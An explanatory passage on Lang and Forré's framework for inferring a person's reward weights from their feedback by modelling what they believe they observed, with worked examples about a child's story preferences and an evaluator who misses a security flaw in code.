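- The feature belief function, ε(o), gives the strength that the person believes each feature has when they see observation o.
- The valid rewards are the reward weights that the learner considers possible in advance.

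If R holds the person's reward weights, then

true value of the behaviour = λ(ξ) · R

feedback from the person = ε(o) · R

The learner uses the second equation to find R from the feedback and then puts R into the first.

In Lang and Forré's simplest example, the learner's goal is to write stories for a child called Alice. It has information on which features children care about and how strongly each is present in four stories, which Alice scores.

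| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 have only two features between them, and the only weights that fit both scores are 2 for a non-linear plot and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. The learner can now work out how much Alice would like any other story.

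Prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback. Suppose the learner already knows that a child's weights for scariness and moral lessons are always equal and opposite. It then doesn't need story 3, because a weight of −1 for moral lessons implies a weight of 1 for scariness.

In this example, Alice understands the stories correctly. The method becomes more useful when the person is mistaken, as in Lang and Forré's example of someone who evaluates computer code and misses a security flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this evaluator gives 3 points for working code and takes away 4 for a security flaw. They see two working programs with the same flaw, but notice it only in the first, so they score the programs −1 and 3. The learner already knows that working code is worth 3 points. What it infers about the flaw depends on which scores it has and whether it models the evaluator's beliefs:

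| | Assumes the evaluator saw both flaws | Knows which flaw the evaluator missed |
|---|---|---|
| Second program only | 0 | Any weight fits |
| Both programs | −2, the best compromise | −4, the true weight |

If a learner has feedback on only the second program and ignores the evaluator's beliefs, it wrongly concludes that the evaluator doesn't mind security flaws. Modelling those beliefs prevents this conclusion but doesn't reveal how much weight the evaluator gives them. To learn the true weight given to security flaws, the learner also needs feedback on a flaw that the evaluator noticed. It can then recover that weight even though the evaluator was wrong about the second program.

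The general condition is that any two sets of valid weights that predict the same feedback must also give every possible behaviour the same value. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it meets this condition. They prove that a model is complete if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the feature combinations that the person believed they saw. The person's beliefs can be inaccurate, but they must be varied enough, and the learner must know what they are.

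Knowing these beliefs is the hardest requirement. The basic theory assumes that the learner knows all four parts of the model, that the person's values are a weighted sum of features, and that their feedback consists of exact scores (an appendix covers choices between options). A belief model with a single feature, "goodness", always fits. It records how good each behaviour is and how good the person thinks it is, so specifying it requires already knowing what the person wants.

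Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the exact one, provided it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the broader model is also complete, the learner still recovers the right values. However, a broader model can leave more possibilities open, so the learner may need more feedback to rule them out. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, on the assumption that these contain the concepts people use, but leave testing this to future work.
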